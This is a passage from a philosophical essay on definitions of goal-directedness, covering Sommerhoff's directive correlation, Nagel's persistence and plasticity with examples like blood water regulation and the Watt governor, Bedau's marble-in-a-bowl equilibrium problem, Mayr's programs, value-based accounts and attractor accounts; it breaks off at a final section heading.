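The embryologist C. H. Waddington reviewed Sommerhoff's book for *Nature* in *The Logic of Adaptation* (1951). Ashby used the book more directly. He matched the terms of Sommerhoff's definition to those of his own theory, though he cautioned that he might be misinterpreting Sommerhoff. The coenetic variable became the disturbance, the focal condition became the outcome, and the circumstance E became the table that fixes the outcome of each combination.

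The last match is loose because the heating table stays the same from night to night, whereas E changes with the weather. E corresponds better to the row that the weather selects. "Disturbance" is also narrower than "coenetic variable", since the position of the food during a rat's training is a coenetic variable but does not threaten the rat. Even so, the comparison gave Sommerhoff's idea a quantitative consequence in the law of requisite variety. Ashby kept returning to the idea. *Directive correlation (Sommerhoff)*, an index to his journals on ashby.info, lists entries from 1958 to 1963 in which he worked on versions of it in set theory, matrices and algebra.

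Another of Ashby's games shows a fault in the definition. One player has five moves and the other has four replies. One reply wins against four of the five moves, so the second player needs a different reply only for the fifth. But that reply also wins against one of the other four moves. A mismatched move and reply can therefore succeed, so Sommerhoff's definition does not apply, even though the second player has to watch the first player's moves to win every time. The same thing happens with fur if a thick coat does no harm in a mild winter.

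The definition would avoid this problem if it required only that no single response succeeds in all the circumstances, rather than that every mismatched pair fails. The player who watches for the fifth move would then qualify. If the opponent never made the fifth move, the same reply would win every time and there would be no directive correlation, which seems the right result.

The choice of focal condition raises a different difficulty. A controller that keeps the room at 20°C also keeps a jar of honey on the shelf at 20°C, with exactly the same settings. The evidence from those nights therefore supports the honey's temperature as the goal just as well as the room's. Further variation can distinguish the two. If someone moves the jar to a cold windowsill, the honey cools and the controller does not respond. Ashby avoided the question in his textbook by assuming that outside considerations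 had already fixed the goal.

Later writers applied the concept to much larger systems. Ramsden (2009), in *Interactomics*, treats directive correlation as the framework that integrates the components of a cell or an organism into a working whole. Fred Emery used it to describe how the parts of an organisation's environment relate to one another, and according to *Fifty Years On* (2026), this version allows much greater precision and quantification. That precision is possible only if the analyst specifies the coenetic variable and its range, which is easy for a heater with one sensor but much harder for a market in which thousands of firms respond to one another.

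### The marble

If someone airs the room with the jammed heater on a 10°C night, the room returns to 20°C even though the heater's output never changes. Ashby allowed for such cases, in which the surroundings absorb part of a disturbance while the regulator does nothing. He also contrasted a tortoise, whose shell passively blocks a blow, with a fencer, who sees the blow coming and parries it. Sommerhoff's definition fits the fencer, because the parry has to match the attack.

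A marble in a bowl looks more like the tortoise, but it does not satisfy the definition if its response is taken to be the force that pushes it back towards the centre. A harder flick produces both a larger displacement and a larger force, and the marble still returns. However, the marble's position on the slope fixes the force, so the two are no more independent than the ends of the see-saw.

The marble's speed is a better candidate, because a marble two centimetres from the centre could be moving at any speed. But if the focal condition is that the marble eventually comes to rest at the bottom, then with some friction it does so from any combination of position and speed that does not carry it over the rim. No mismatched pair fails, so the definition excludes the marble again, though for a different reason than before.

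A more contrived focal condition avoids both obstacles. In a shallow round bowl with very little friction, a marble takes almost the same time to reach the bottom from four centimetres away as from two. Let the focal condition be that the marble passes through the bottom exactly that long after its release, and let the coenetic variable be its release distance. Halfway through the interval, a marble released from four centimetres is twice as far from the bottom as one released from two, and is moving twice as fast. Either combination brings the marble to the bottom on time. With the larger distance and the lower speed it would arrive late, and with the smaller distance and the higher speed it would arrive early. Position and speed are independent, the release distance affects both, and only matched pairs bring the marble to the bottom on time, so the marble satisfies the definition.

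The natural reply is that a marble's speed is not a response to its position. Sommerhoff could require R and E to belong to different parts of the system. This would exclude the marble but not the bled rabbit, because the rabbit's bone marrow makes new red cells when its bloodstream has too few.

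## Nagel's account of persistence and plasticity

Ernest Nagel, a philosopher at Columbia University, based his account of goal-directedness on compensation between the parts of a system. When a rabbit loses blood, for example, a change in its bone marrow makes up for the change in its bloodstream. Nagel set out the account in *The Structure of Science* (1961), drawing on Sommerhoff and on Norbert Wiener's cybernetics. He returned to it in two lectures at Columbia in March 1977, where he answered an objection Woodfield had raised to one of his conditions.

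### The model of 1961

Nagel considered a system, S, and a state, G, that the system can be in. Suppose that three parts of the system, A, B and C, together determine whether S is in G. Nagel called these parts "directively organized" with respect to G if, over some period, the following holds:

1. While S is in G, a change can occur in A that would take S out of G if nothing else changed.
2. That change in A leads to changes in B and C.
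3. The changes in B and C would also take S out of G if A had stayed the same.
4. All the changes together leave S in G.

Two people in a rowing boat illustrate this. If one leans to the left, the boat tips unless the other leans equally far to the right. The second person's lean alone would also tip the boat, but together the two movements keep it level. Here S is the boat with both people in it, and G is the state of being level.

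Nagel states the four conditions without referring to a purpose. G is the state that the compensating changes preserve, and it need not be good for anyone. The conditions also allow for degrees, since B and C may be able to compensate for a wide or narrow range of changes in A. Nagel first assumed constant surroundings to keep the model simple, then replaced the change in A with a change in the surroundings.

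Compensation takes time in most real systems, so S may leave G briefly before it returns. Bedau notes in *Goal-directed systems and the good* that accounts of this kind also cover systems that swing around their goal or get ever closer to it without reaching it.

### Water in the blood

Nagel (1977), in *Goal-Directed Processes in Biology*, used the water in a mammal's blood as an example, simplifying the physiology in Walter Cannon's *The Wisdom of the Body*. The blood stays at about 90 per cent water. (This figure fits plasma, the liquid that carries the blood cells; whole blood is nearer 80 per cent.) Drinking raises the percentage and sweating lowers it. According to Garson's *Function and Teleology*, the kidneys remove water from the blood faster if the percentage rises far above 90, and the muscles release water into the blood faster if it falls far below.

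Suppose a child has 1,000 grams of plasma, of which 900 grams are water. The table gives the percentage of water after each combination of disturbance and response, ignoring any other exchange of water with the body.

| Disturbance | Kidneys remove an extra 100 g | No response | Muscles release an extra 100 g |
|---|---|---|---|
| A drink adds 100 g | 90.0% | 90.9% | 91.7% |
| None | 88.9% | 90.0% | 90.9% |
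| Sweating removes 100 g | 87.5% | 88.9% | 90.0% |

In Nagel's model, G is a water content of 90 per cent, A is the water that the child gains by drinking or loses by sweating, B is the kidneys' rate of removal and C is the muscles' rate of release. A drink alone would raise the percentage to 90.9, but the kidneys bring it back to 90. If the kidneys removed the same extra water when the child had drunk nothing, the percentage would fall to 88.9, so the kidneys' response meets the third condition too. The kidneys and muscles do not need to respond to each other because, as Bedau points out, the concentration of water in the blood directly controls both.

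In his 1977 lectures, Nagel states the two criteria without symbolic notation. A system is persistent if it can, within limits, adjust its behaviour to internal or external events that threaten to prevent the goal. It is plastic if it can reach the goal by alternative paths or from different starting positions. The regulation of the blood's water content is persistent because the organs respond to both drinking and sweating. It is plastic with regard to starting positions because the water content returns to 90 percent from above and below.

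It is also plastic in its routes. After the child has sweated out 100 grams of water, the muscles could release an extra 100 grams, or release an extra 60 while the kidneys retain 40 that they would otherwise have removed. Garson reports another case from the philosopher David Hull, in which sweating may remove surplus water if the kidneys fail to do so, although no single feedback loop clearly governs both. Nagel's definitions cover this case because they require compensation but do not specify its mechanism. Nagel had already pointed out the limitations of negative feedback as an analysis of goal-directedness in 1953.

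The phrase "within limits" matters because every regulator can fail. Someone who drinks several litres of water in an hour may take in more than healthy kidneys can remove, dangerously diluting the blood. The kidneys still regulate the blood over the ordinary range.

Suppes (2012), in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures Teleology Revisited*, explains that the knee-jerk reflex, Nagel's counterexample to Mayr, has no persistence. A tap below the kneecap makes the leg kick, but if someone holds the leg down, the reflex has no other way to produce the kick.

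### Independence and the Watt governor

Like Sommerhoff, Nagel required the variables that control the system to be independent, meaning that, within certain limits, any value of one must be compatible with any value of the others at the same moment. Suppes treats this as a problem that Nagel had not discussed in 1961, but Bedau traces the requirement to a page of Nagel's 1961 book, where it is a routine safeguard against redundant descriptions. The new material in 1977 was Nagel's answer to Woodfield's objection.

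The independence requirement is easy to justify. The radius of a spherical balloon fixes its volume, so listing the two as separate variables would describe one fact twice. If the balloon shrank, the change in volume would not be a response to the change in radius. Nagel also used the requirement to exclude the pendulum, whose position fixes the force that pulls it back, just as a marble's position in a bowl does.

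Woodfield objected that the requirement also seems to exclude systems that plainly have goals. The better a regulator works, the more closely its response matches the disturbance, and the more clearly it seems to violate Nagel's requirement that the two be independent. In the blood example, when there are 100 extra grams of water, properly working kidneys remove 100 extra grams.

Nagel replied with the example of the governor James Watt fitted to steam engines. The engine turns an upright spindle from which two heavy balls hang on hinged arms. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards, and the arms move a lever that partly closes the steam valve, which slows the engine down. For example, if a mill switches off half its looms, the load on the engine falls and its speed starts to rise, but the governor reduces the steam and keeps the rise small.

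While the engine runs, its speed and the spread of the governor's arms vary together. But if someone unhitches the governor, any engine speed is compatible with any spread of the arms, because no known law of nature connects the two. The engine can race while the arms hang straight down. Nagel concluded that his requirement should be only that the variables are independent apart from any match the system itself brings about. He added that if the relation between the arms and the engine's speed were a law of nature, the engine with its governor would not count as goal-directed.

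The same test works for the blood. Once a surgeon takes out a kidney for transplant, it no longer responds to how much its donor drinks. The match between how much a person drinks and how much water the kidneys remove therefore depends on the body's organisation as well as on the laws of physics and chemistry.

However, the result depends on which variables one compares. A simple governor obeys the equation

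cos θ = g/(Lω²)

where θ is the angle between each arm and the spindle, g is the acceleration due to gravity, L is the length of the arm and ω is the speed of the spindle in radians per second. With arms 30 centimetres long, the angle is about 34 degrees at 60 turns a minute and about 58 degrees at 75. This relation still holds if someone takes the governor off the engine and turns it by hand on a workbench. The arms are therefore independent of the engine's speed but not of the spindle's, even though the two speeds are the same whenever a one-to-one drive connects them.

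Nagel did not make clear which variables have to be independent. They could be all the variables that affect the system, the disturbing and restoring forces, or only the separate restoring forces. Bedau argues that none of these readings gives an acceptable test. Nagel's answer to Woodfield relies on a distinction between laws of nature and regularities that hold only in particular structures. Nagel defended this distinction but accepted that a system's classification may depend on the state of knowledge and the viewer's perspective.

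### How Nagel differs from Sommerhoff

Sommerhoff's definition concerns a response and a circumstance that share an earlier cause, whereas Nagel's concerns a change in one part of a system and the changes that follow in others. The blood example fits both. In Sommerhoff's terms, the drink is the coenetic variable, the water it adds to the blood is the circumstance, and the kidneys' increased removal of water is the response. Nagel does not require a cause separate from the disturbance, so he can start with the added water and ask how the kidneys respond.

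Like Sommerhoff's definition, the 1961 model wrongly excludes some adjustments to threats. Its third condition requires that an adjustment do harm when there is no threat. If G is an animal's survival, a thick coat that compensates for the cold but does no harm in mild weather fails this condition. The 1977 definition of persistence avoids this fault because it requires only that the animal adjust to a threat.

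Nagel's account of independence distinguishes laws of nature from the structure of the system, which gives it a criterion that Sommerhoff's lacked. Sommerhoff wanted to exclude a see-saw but gave no reason for treating its pivot as fixed and a heating controller's wire as removable. Nagel's criterion does not exclude the see-saw, because the pivot is part of the structure, just as the wire is. Without the pivot, each end of the plank can be at almost any height, whatever the height of the other, so the see-saw passes the same test as the governor.

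Internal organisation also matters more to Nagel than to Sommerhoff. He could apply his definition to a gun and a distant aircraft, or to a line of descent over thousands of years, without treating either as a single organised system. Nagel attributes the goal to a system, so to apply his model one has to divide that system into parts and find out how they affect one another.

Nagel argues that people recognise goal-directed processes by watching them, without seeing Mayr's program. His own independence condition adds to the difficulties of this argument. An observer cannot establish that an engine meets the condition just by watching it run, because the engine's speed and the spread of the governor's arms always vary together. The observer has to unhitch the governor or know how it works.

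### Teleological statements in causal terms

Nagel's larger aim was to show that biology does not need its own logic of explanation. In the closing paragraph of his 1961 discussion of teleology, which Suppes quotes, he accepted that biologists use teleological explanations far more than physicists do, and that these explanations are legitimate for systems with the right character. But he denied that they differ radically in pattern from explanations in physics.

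Nagel uses his model to translate statements about goals into ordinary causal claims. On his account, to say that the kidneys and muscles work to keep the blood at 90 per cent water means that drinking and sweating would by themselves change the percentage, but that they also cause changes in the organs that bring it back. As Suppes explains in his 1980 review, the analysis uses no specifically biological terms and no other words that suggest purpose, so it applies equally to mammals and steam engines.

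Statements about functions need a different translation. Ayala (1970), in *Teleological Explanations in Evolutionary Biology*, reconstructs Nagel's treatment of the statement that the function of gills in fish is respiration. Nagel regarded it as a compressed argument:

- Fish respire in water that contains dissolved oxygen.
- Fish without gills do not respire, even in such water.
- Therefore fish have gills.

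"Fish" here means animals with the characteristic anatomy and physiology of fish, so an imaginary creature that breathes under water in some other way is not a counterexample. But the description of that anatomy must leave out the gills, or the conclusion would follow trivially. Nagel thought that the compressed statement about function differs from the full argument only in emphasis. The statement stresses what gills do for the fish, while the full argument stresses the conditions a fish needs to respire.

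If the two forms are equivalent, we should also be able to describe ordinary physical processes as if they had goals. Physicists can do this to some extent: Suppes mentions Nagel's point that extremal principles allow a teleological formulation of classical mechanics. For example, of all the paths a thrown ball could take between two nearby points in a given time, it takes the one with the least action, a quantity that physicists calculate from the ball's kinetic and potential energy along the way. Newton's laws give the same path from the ball's initial position and velocity, so the teleological wording is no evidence of a goal, even though it sounds as if the ball compared the paths beforehand.

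Yet it seems wrong to say that a stone falls in order to reach the ground, and Ayala's main objection to Nagel's translation starts here. He agrees that the translation preserves the explicit content of a teleological explanation, but holds that the original also implies that the system is directively organised, as a fish is but a falling stone is not. If the translation omits this implication, it loses part of the explanation.

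Nagel replied that this "surplus meaning" can itself be stated in causal language. His model does this through four conditions that state what directive organisation consists in. They also explain why the stone is different. If a ledge stops its fall, no other part of the stone changes to get it past the ledge. Ayala, who had shown Nagel an earlier version of his paper, thought this reply irrelevant. He quoted Nagel's remark that the value of an explanation depends on its role in inquiry and communication, and argued that biologists cannot do without teleological language.

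A biologist who writes "in order to" may avoid listing a page of conditions and tell readers at once what kind of system to expect. That is a good reason to keep the phrase, but it does not show that the list of conditions would leave anything out. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996, revised February 2026), the prevailing view is that modern biology cannot eliminate teleological notions because they play an important explanatory role. Biologists can accept that and still agree with Nagel that a longer causal statement is available.

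Ayala has a stronger argument about origins. He holds that a teleological account of gills also implies that gills came to exist because they serve respiration. Nagel's three-line argument does not include this claim. It gives a reason to believe that fish have gills but does not explain why they have them, just as a lit lamp gives a reason to believe that the power is on but does not explain why there is power. Ayala quotes Nagel's claim that a teleological explanation can always be transformed into a causal one, which was too strong for gills. Nagel's later view was more careful. Suppes reports in his review that in the 1977 lectures Nagel treated explanations of goal-directed behaviour as causal but explanations by function as non-causal.

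The missing claim about origins does not require a special logic either. Ayala himself explains the origin of gills by natural selection, which he describes as purely mechanistic. Earlier fish whose gills worked better left more descendants, which inherited those gills. Adding this history makes the translation longer but keeps it causal.

In his 1977 lectures, Nagel criticised Larry Wright, who modelled biological functions on the functions that people consciously give to things. For Nagel, as Garson explains, a part's function is its contribution to a goal of the system that contains it. The kidneys' function is to remove surplus water because doing so now helps to keep the blood at 90 per cent water. This definition does not refer to a part's history, so an artificial kidney that made the same contribution would have the same function, although it had no ancestors.

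## Why a marble in a bowl passes the test

Nagel's definitions of persistence and plasticity fit the regulation of water in the blood, but they also fit a marble in a bowl. Bedau calls the task of excluding such cases the equilibrium problem. The argument behind it is short:

1. The marble is plastic, because it reaches the bottom from any point on the inside of the bowl.
2. The marble is persistent, because it returns to the bottom after a flick.
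3. The marble has no goal.
4. Therefore a system can be plastic and persistent without having a goal, and the two criteria are not sufficient for goal-directedness.

The marble is plastic mainly in that it can reach the bottom from different starting positions. If someone glues a low wall across the slope, a marble released above it stops against the wall, whereas a rat would look for a way around. But Nagel's definition requires only different starts or different routes, so the first premise is true.

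The second premise is less obvious, since Nagel requires a persistent system to adjust its behaviour. In this case, the pull on the marble changes with its position. In a bowl shaped like part of a sphere with a ten-centimetre radius, the pull along the surface is zero at the bottom. It equals a fifth of the marble's weight two centimetres from the centre, and two fifths at four centimetres. If the pull had stayed at zero after the flick, the marble would not have come back.

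Many other systems behave the same way. A pendulum slowed by friction hangs straight down again after a gust of wind, and a hot iron cools to the temperature of the room. A definition cannot simply exclude everything that restores an equilibrium, because the kidneys and muscles do that too when they keep the blood at 90 per cent water.

One possible reply is that the marble lacks a goal only because nobody cares where it comes to rest. Bedau objects that this would make all goal-directedness depend on the existence of people, that it would deny goals to undiscovered forms of life, and that someone who cared a great deal about the marble would not give it a goal by doing so. He therefore looks for a further condition that excludes the marble, and tries six.

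### More variables and more forces

Pendulums and marbles seem too simple to have goals, and Nagel's independence requirement can be read as demanding more complexity, with at least two independent variables governing the system. Bedau grants that this excludes an ideal pendulum, on which only gravity acts, but he describes two other pendulums that meet the condition and still have no goals. In the first, the bob hangs from a rubber band whose length varies with the air temperature. The temperature can't be worked out from the strength of gravity, so the two variables are independent. The second pendulum hangs from a balloon that rises and falls with the air pressure, and gravity weakens slightly as the balloon rises, by about 0.3 per cent at ten kilometres.

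These counterexamples work, and they are common, since air resistance affects every ordinary pendulum. The condition may not exclude even the ideal case, because a marble's position and speed are already two independent variables.

The temperature affects how quickly the bob swings back, but does not bring it back. A stricter condition would count only restoring forces and require two of them. The kidneys and muscles meet it, but so does a pendulum with a steel bob above a magnet. Gravity and the magnet both pull the bob towards its lowest point, and either could act without the other. Bedau is surely right that adding a magnet does not give a pendulum a goal. The condition also excludes genuine cases of goal-directedness, such as a steam engine with a Watt governor, which has only one valve to restore its speed.

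Gravity and the magnet do not work together, so a defender might require the restoring forces to be coordinated. Bedau objects that this requirement excludes the kidneys and muscles, because the concentration of water in the blood controls each of them directly, just as the position of the bob determines both the pull of gravity along its path and the pull of the magnet. He adds that some complicated equilibrium systems still meet the requirement.

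His objection relies on Nagel's simplified physiology. In a real mammal, the brain detects the concentration of the blood, triggers thirst and releases a hormone that makes the kidneys hold back water, so drinking and excretion are coordinated to some extent. But coordination is hard to define in a way that gives the right results. If a common cause is enough, the magnetic pendulum passes, but if a common controller must govern the forces, a room with one heater fails because the thermostat has no second device to coordinate.

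### Separating the disturbance from the response

Nagel's requirement could also mean that whatever pushes a system off course must be independent of whatever brings it back. This excludes the marble and all the pendulums discussed so far. Bedau says this is because their disturbing and restoring forces are equal and opposite, but that is true only while something holds the marble still on the slope. Although no disturbing force remains after release, the marble's distance from the centre still determines the force pulling it back, which is enough to violate the condition.

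Woodfield's criticism defeats this version, which excludes the kidneys as well as the marble. Its condition that any response could accompany any disturbance also conflicts with persistence, which requires the response to compensate for the disturbance. No system can satisfy both requirements over the same range, so a definition that combined them would apply to nothing.

Nagel answered Woodfield by disregarding any match that the system itself brings about, such as the one between an engine and its governor. Bedau replies by imagining that the bowl is shattered. Without the sides, the marble can lie at any distance from where the bottom used to be without being pulled towards it. The bowl's structure therefore brought about the match between distance and pull, just as the linkage brought about the match between governor and engine, so the marble passes the test.

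A defender of Nagel could object that unhitching a governor leaves its arms free to spread to any angle, whereas shattering the bowl removes the restoring pull, so there is no second variable to compare with the first. This objection doesn't apply if the marble is instead on a flat tray that someone can tilt. When the marble is two centimetres from the centre, the pull along the tray can have a wide range of strengths in any direction, depending on the tilt. No law of nature ties the marble's distance to the pull. Tugby says the ball in the bowl is excluded because the laws of motion fix both variables, but they do so only for a bowl of a given shape. So Bedau's objection succeeds, and Nagel's final version is too permissive.

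### Indirect causes

The sixth condition, which Bedau takes from the philosopher Robert Van Gulick, is that the causal connection between disturbance and response must not be simple and direct. This condition seems to exclude the marble but include a guided missile or a woodpecker searching for grubs.

Bedau answers by describing an absurdly complex pendulum. A steel bob hangs on a rubber band from a balloon, above an electromagnet, and the whole apparatus hangs from the bob of a second pendulum inside a gravity-free chamber. A generator at a distant waterfall powers the electromagnet. The number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge determines the temperature in the chamber, which in turn determines the length of the rubber band. Bedau concludes that no amount of complexity would turn a pendulum into a goal-directed system.

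This example does not establish that conclusion. If a draught moves the bob, the electromagnet pulls it back directly, so the connection between disturbance and response is still simple. The waterfall and the traffic affect only the strength of the magnet and the length of the band. Suppose instead that the connection between disturbance and response is longer, so that a camera measures how far the bob has moved, a computer calculates the force needed, and a motor pulls the bob back. This pendulum works much like a thermostat, and it is no longer obvious that it has no goal.

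A better counterexample would have a long connection and no controller, as the Earth's carbon dioxide cycle does. When volcanoes add carbon dioxide to the air, the planet warms and more rain falls. Rocks then weather faster, which removes carbon dioxide over hundreds of thousands of years. Few people would say the Earth has the goal of a steady climate, though Tugby thinks the water and rock cycles might well be goal-directed. The condition may also exclude genuine cases, such as an old thermostat, whose metal strip and switch are about as simple and direct as a control mechanism can be.

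Bedau's six conditions do not include the familiar requirement of negative feedback. Tugby notes that this requirement excludes pendulums and balls in bowls, because they have nothing like a sensor whose readings adjust their output. Bedau discusses feedback accounts only in a note, where he asserts that similar conclusions apply to such accounts. A different weakness of the feedback requirement is that it excludes some searches for things that do not exist. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, recall Israel Scheffler's example of people who look for the philosopher's stone or the Holy Grail, neither of which can send them a signal. Other theorists exclude the marble by requiring a goal to be a state far from equilibrium.

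### Natural law and programs

Ernst Mayr's solution was to classify processes by what controls them. In *The Idea of Teleology*, Mayr (1992) calls a process "teleomatic" if natural laws and external conditions alone bring it to its end, as when a river flows into the sea, a piece of iron cools or a stone falls to the ground. Such a process has an endpoint but no goal. A process is "teleonomic" if it owes its direction to a program. The marble's return is teleomatic, so a definition of goal-directedness that requires a program excludes it.

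Programmed processes also obey natural laws, so distinguishing them from other processes depends on what counts as a program. Mayr defines a program as coded or prearranged information that controls a process and leads it towards a goal. It contains a blueprint of the goal and instructions for using it. A closed program has all its instructions in the DNA, as most insect instincts seem to. An open program takes in further information during life. For example, a gosling's program makes it follow a parent, but experience determines which animal or object it treats as its parent. Other programs are in the nervous system, such as the one behind a turkey's courtship display. These develop under the control of DNA but then work independently of it.

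This definition uses the word "goal", so it cannot explain what a goal is. It could still sort the cases if we had another way to recognise coded information, but loaded dice show how hard that is. Mayr once suggested that loaded dice might count as teleonomic because someone fixed them to give a wanted result, but by 1992 he regarded human artefacts as mere analogues. A loaded die tends to settle with its heavy side down for much the same reason that a marble settles at the bottom of a bowl, so if the hidden weight is prearranged information, the curve that a potter gives to the bowl is too.

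The history of a program does not help either. *A Selection of Passages from Ernst Mayr* (Junger, 1993) reproduces parts of a 1988 book in which Mayr says it does not matter whether a program arose by a lucky mutation, gradual selection or learning. He also says that a programmed computer can act purposefully. A human maker is therefore no reason to deny that a machine has a goal, and the only remaining reason would be that it has no program. Mayr also holds that feedback makes goal-seeking more precise but does not determine the goal. In his examples, the person who sets a thermostat determines the temperature of the house, and the naval officer who fires a torpedo determines its target. This is only partly true of the Mark 24, because the airman chose where to drop it but its circuit made it steer towards noise.

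Nagel and the German philosopher Eve-Marie Engels both doubted that Mayr could distinguish programs from natural laws. Engels pointed out that a stone's fall is predictable, and Nagel made a similar argument about radioactive decay. Mayr replied that if predictability were enough to show a program, a stone that fell in the mountains and killed someone would have been programmed to kill. This doesn't follow, because Engels could say that the stone was programmed only to fall and that the death was a side effect, just as a migrating bird that hits a window was programmed only to fly south.

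Mayr's better reply is that every piece of uranium decays according to the same laws, whereas programs are highly specific and often unique. This distinguishes a program from the properties of a substance but not from a shape, and the marble's resting place depends on the shape of its particular bowl. According to *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures Teleology Revisited*, Nagel concluded that teleomatic and teleonomic processes are hard to tell apart in general.

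Nagel's other objection was that the knee-jerk reflex is programmed but has no goal. Mayr answered that the eyelid is clearly programmed to close when something threatens the eye, whereas the knee-jerk seems to be an irrelevant property of certain nerves, as heart sounds are irrelevant to the working of the heart. But both reflexes depend on nerves that develop under the control of DNA, and he distinguishes them by the fact that closing the eye benefits the animal.

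### Value as the missing ingredient

Bedau argues that an equilibrium system has no goal if its return to equilibrium is of no value to anything. By value he means that it promotes the interests of something that can be better or worse off in its own right, whatever anyone else wants from it. Water is good for a plant in this sense. A whirlpool in a draining bath also needs water to continue, but the water is not good for the whirlpool because it has no interests.

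To support the diagnosis, Bedau imagines two cases in which the marble moves exactly as before but its movement now benefits someone. In the first, an animal's sense of balance comes from an organ like a marble in a bowl. In the second, people place a bowl with a marble in it on a surface and watch the marble to find out how stable the surface is. In both cases, the marble's movement contributes to a goal. Complexity alone does not explain the change, since an equilibrium system could be part of a solar system with many planets, rings and moons without either system having a goal.

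These examples show that value can give the marble a function, which is not the same as a goal. Tugby's examples of this difference are coat pegs and fridge magnets, which have functions when people use them but are too simple to have goals. In the marble examples, balance is a goal of the animal, and measuring stability is a goal of the person. This is compatible with Bedau's description of the organ and the instrument as parts of goal-directed systems. He also claims only that value is necessary for a goal, so a valuable equilibrium system might still lack one.

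Weapons are a natural test of whether value is necessary. A torpedo that sinks a submarine is a disaster for its crew but benefits the ships the submarine was hunting. A torpedo that misses may benefit nobody. Bedau allows for such cases in a note, saying that a system need not actually be of value if an appropriate person believed or intended it to be.

Suppose a fault in the circuit makes a torpedo ignore propellers and steer towards whales. It turns when a whale turns and can find one from any direction. Nobody benefits from this, intended it or believed it would be useful. On Bedau's account, reaching whales is not the torpedo's goal, and it is just a defective submarine hunter. He would welcome this result, because he complains that purely behavioural accounts assign the wrong goals to defective systems. Tugby reports that in 1950 Rosenblueth and Wiener drew the opposite lesson from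 a weapon that ends up killing unintended targets, which is that a machine's goal can differ from its designer's intention.

To predict where the torpedo will go next, someone needs to know that it is following whales. Persistence and plasticity were meant to capture this kind of fact, rather than what the torpedo was for, which an inspector would need to know to tell whether it is faulty. For the purpose of prediction, then, the torpedo has a goal, even though the goal has no value.

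A self-destructive habit is easier to fit into the account. A smoker who finds one shop closed walks to another, and if they are all closed he asks a neighbour for a cigarette. Smoking harms him, but it relieves his craving, so Bedau could say that it has some value for him. Nearly everything people pursue satisfies some desire, though, so the condition would then exclude almost nothing that people do.

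A dog that licks a wound until the wound cannot heal is a harder case. If a collar blocks one way of reaching the wound, the dog tries another, and it presumably has no beliefs about whether licking is good for it. A defender could reply, as with the smoker, that licking soothes the dog. Or the defender could say that licking wounds is usually good for dogs. The value then lies in what dogs in general do, or did in the past, rather than in what this dog is doing, and the account needs a rule for choosing the comparison group.

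Bedau also needs to explain why a plant has interests and a whirlpool does not. He leaves this to a theory of value, though he argues that biologists can investigate whether a plant is healthy. An old answer in ethics is that a thing's good consists in fulfilling its natural function or end. But if goals also depend on what is good, each idea is defined in terms of the other. Bedau thinks that concepts can be informative even when they are circular in this way. Even if he is right, the circle does not help settle a disputed case. To find out whether a whirlpool has a goal, we would first have to know whether it has interests, which would depend on whether it has a goal.

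### Admitting the marble in a low degree

The remaining option is to reject the third premise and accept that the marble has a goal. Rosenblueth and Wiener accepted similar cases in 1950, when they gave a magnetic compass and a weighted roulette wheel as examples of goal-directed systems. Tugby suggests that a ball in a bowl might be goal-directed to a lesser degree than a homing missile. The ball returns to the bottom only from inside the bowl.

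Nagel objected that if such systems were admitted, the term would apply to "well nigh all processes" and become superfluous, because it would no longer mark a difference. This objection is serious if a system either has a goal or does not, but much weaker if goal-directedness comes in degrees. Every object has a temperature, and the concept is still useful because some objects are hotter than others. Nagel himself held that systems can be directively organised to different degrees, so he needed a further reason to put the marble at zero, which his independence condition was supposed to provide.

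Lee and McShea also treat goal-directedness as a continuum, with no score above which a system counts as goal-directed. They designed their measures for systems that people already agree have goals. Their approach lets researchers compare two bacteria without first deciding whether a marble has a goal, but it does not show that a marble has one.

Anyone who counts the marble as goal-directed to a low degree must also explain why the degree is low. One possible explanation is that the marble can recover from few kinds of disturbance. It recovers from a flick, but a wall across the slope or a blob of glue can stop it for good. A homing torpedo can recover both when a current pushes it aside and when its target turns. The size of the disturbances alone does not explain the low degree. A marble in a bowl a metre wide can return from ten times as far away as one in a bowl ten centimetres wide,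 but it would be odd to call it ten times as goal-directed. If the degree depends on the variety of disturbances as well as their size, a rat that can walk, swim or climb to its food ranks far above a marble in a bowl of any width.

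## Goals as attractors and Flint's optimizing systems

A marble in a bowl and a warm-blooded animal both recover from disturbances, and the mathematics of changing systems describes both recoveries in the same way. Heylighen, a Belgian cyberneticist, builds on this similarity by identifying a goal with an attractor, but he requires the attractor to be far from equilibrium, so that the system would drift away from it without a continuing supply of energy. A marble at the bottom of a bowl stays there without any supply of energy, so it has no goal on his account.

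### From an attractor to the criteria

A healthy person's core temperature, for example, stays near 37°C. Principia Cybernetica Web gives the tolerable range as roughly 35 to 40°C, and allows a goal to be a set of acceptable states like this one instead of a single state. The example can be described in a state space with three dimensions: core temperature, muscle heat production, and blood flow through the skin. A person at rest in mild weather occupies a small region of this space, and the surrounding states lead back to it.

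Equifinality follows directly from the definition of a basin of attraction. A swimmer at 36°C and a runner at 38°C both end up near 37°C. The system is plastic because the swimmer gets there by shivering and the runner by sweating. It is also persistent. If a cold shower interrupts the runner's recovery, it moves him to another state in the basin, and the path from there still leads to the attractor.

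Concerted action means that several parts change together in a way that serves the goal. The attractor is a region of the whole space, so the swimmer is not back in it until her temperature, muscle heat and blood flow have all returned to normal. Near the attractor, her temperature falls when it is too high and rises when it is too low, which is the pattern negative feedback produces. This holds only within the basin. In severe hypothermia, below about 28°C, shivering has stopped, and a person who stays in the cold keeps cooling.

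The derivations of equifinality and persistence are sound, but an attractor alone does not guarantee concerted action. Two houses with separate thermostats form a system with an attractor where both houses are at 20°C, yet the heaters do not work together, because neither would behave differently if someone demolished the other house. The parts also have to affect one another, and Busseniers and colleagues explicitly require the parts of a goal-directed system to work together. An attractor does not guarantee negative feedback in the engineer's sense either, since the room with frozen pipes has an attractor but no working controller.

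Another difficulty is that a system can never leave a strict attractor, whereas people and animals leave most of their goals behind. *Cybernetic Principles of Aging and Rejuvenation* (2014) replaces the strict notion with a degree of attractiveness, defined as the probability that the system enters a region minus the probability that it leaves. A wide basin makes entry more likely, and a deep one makes exit less likely. This still does not fit a thirsty animal, which finds water, drinks and reliably walks away. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, treat goals as transient attractors that come and go as the animal acts and that serve its longer-term task of maintaining itself.

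### Testing the far-from-equilibrium condition

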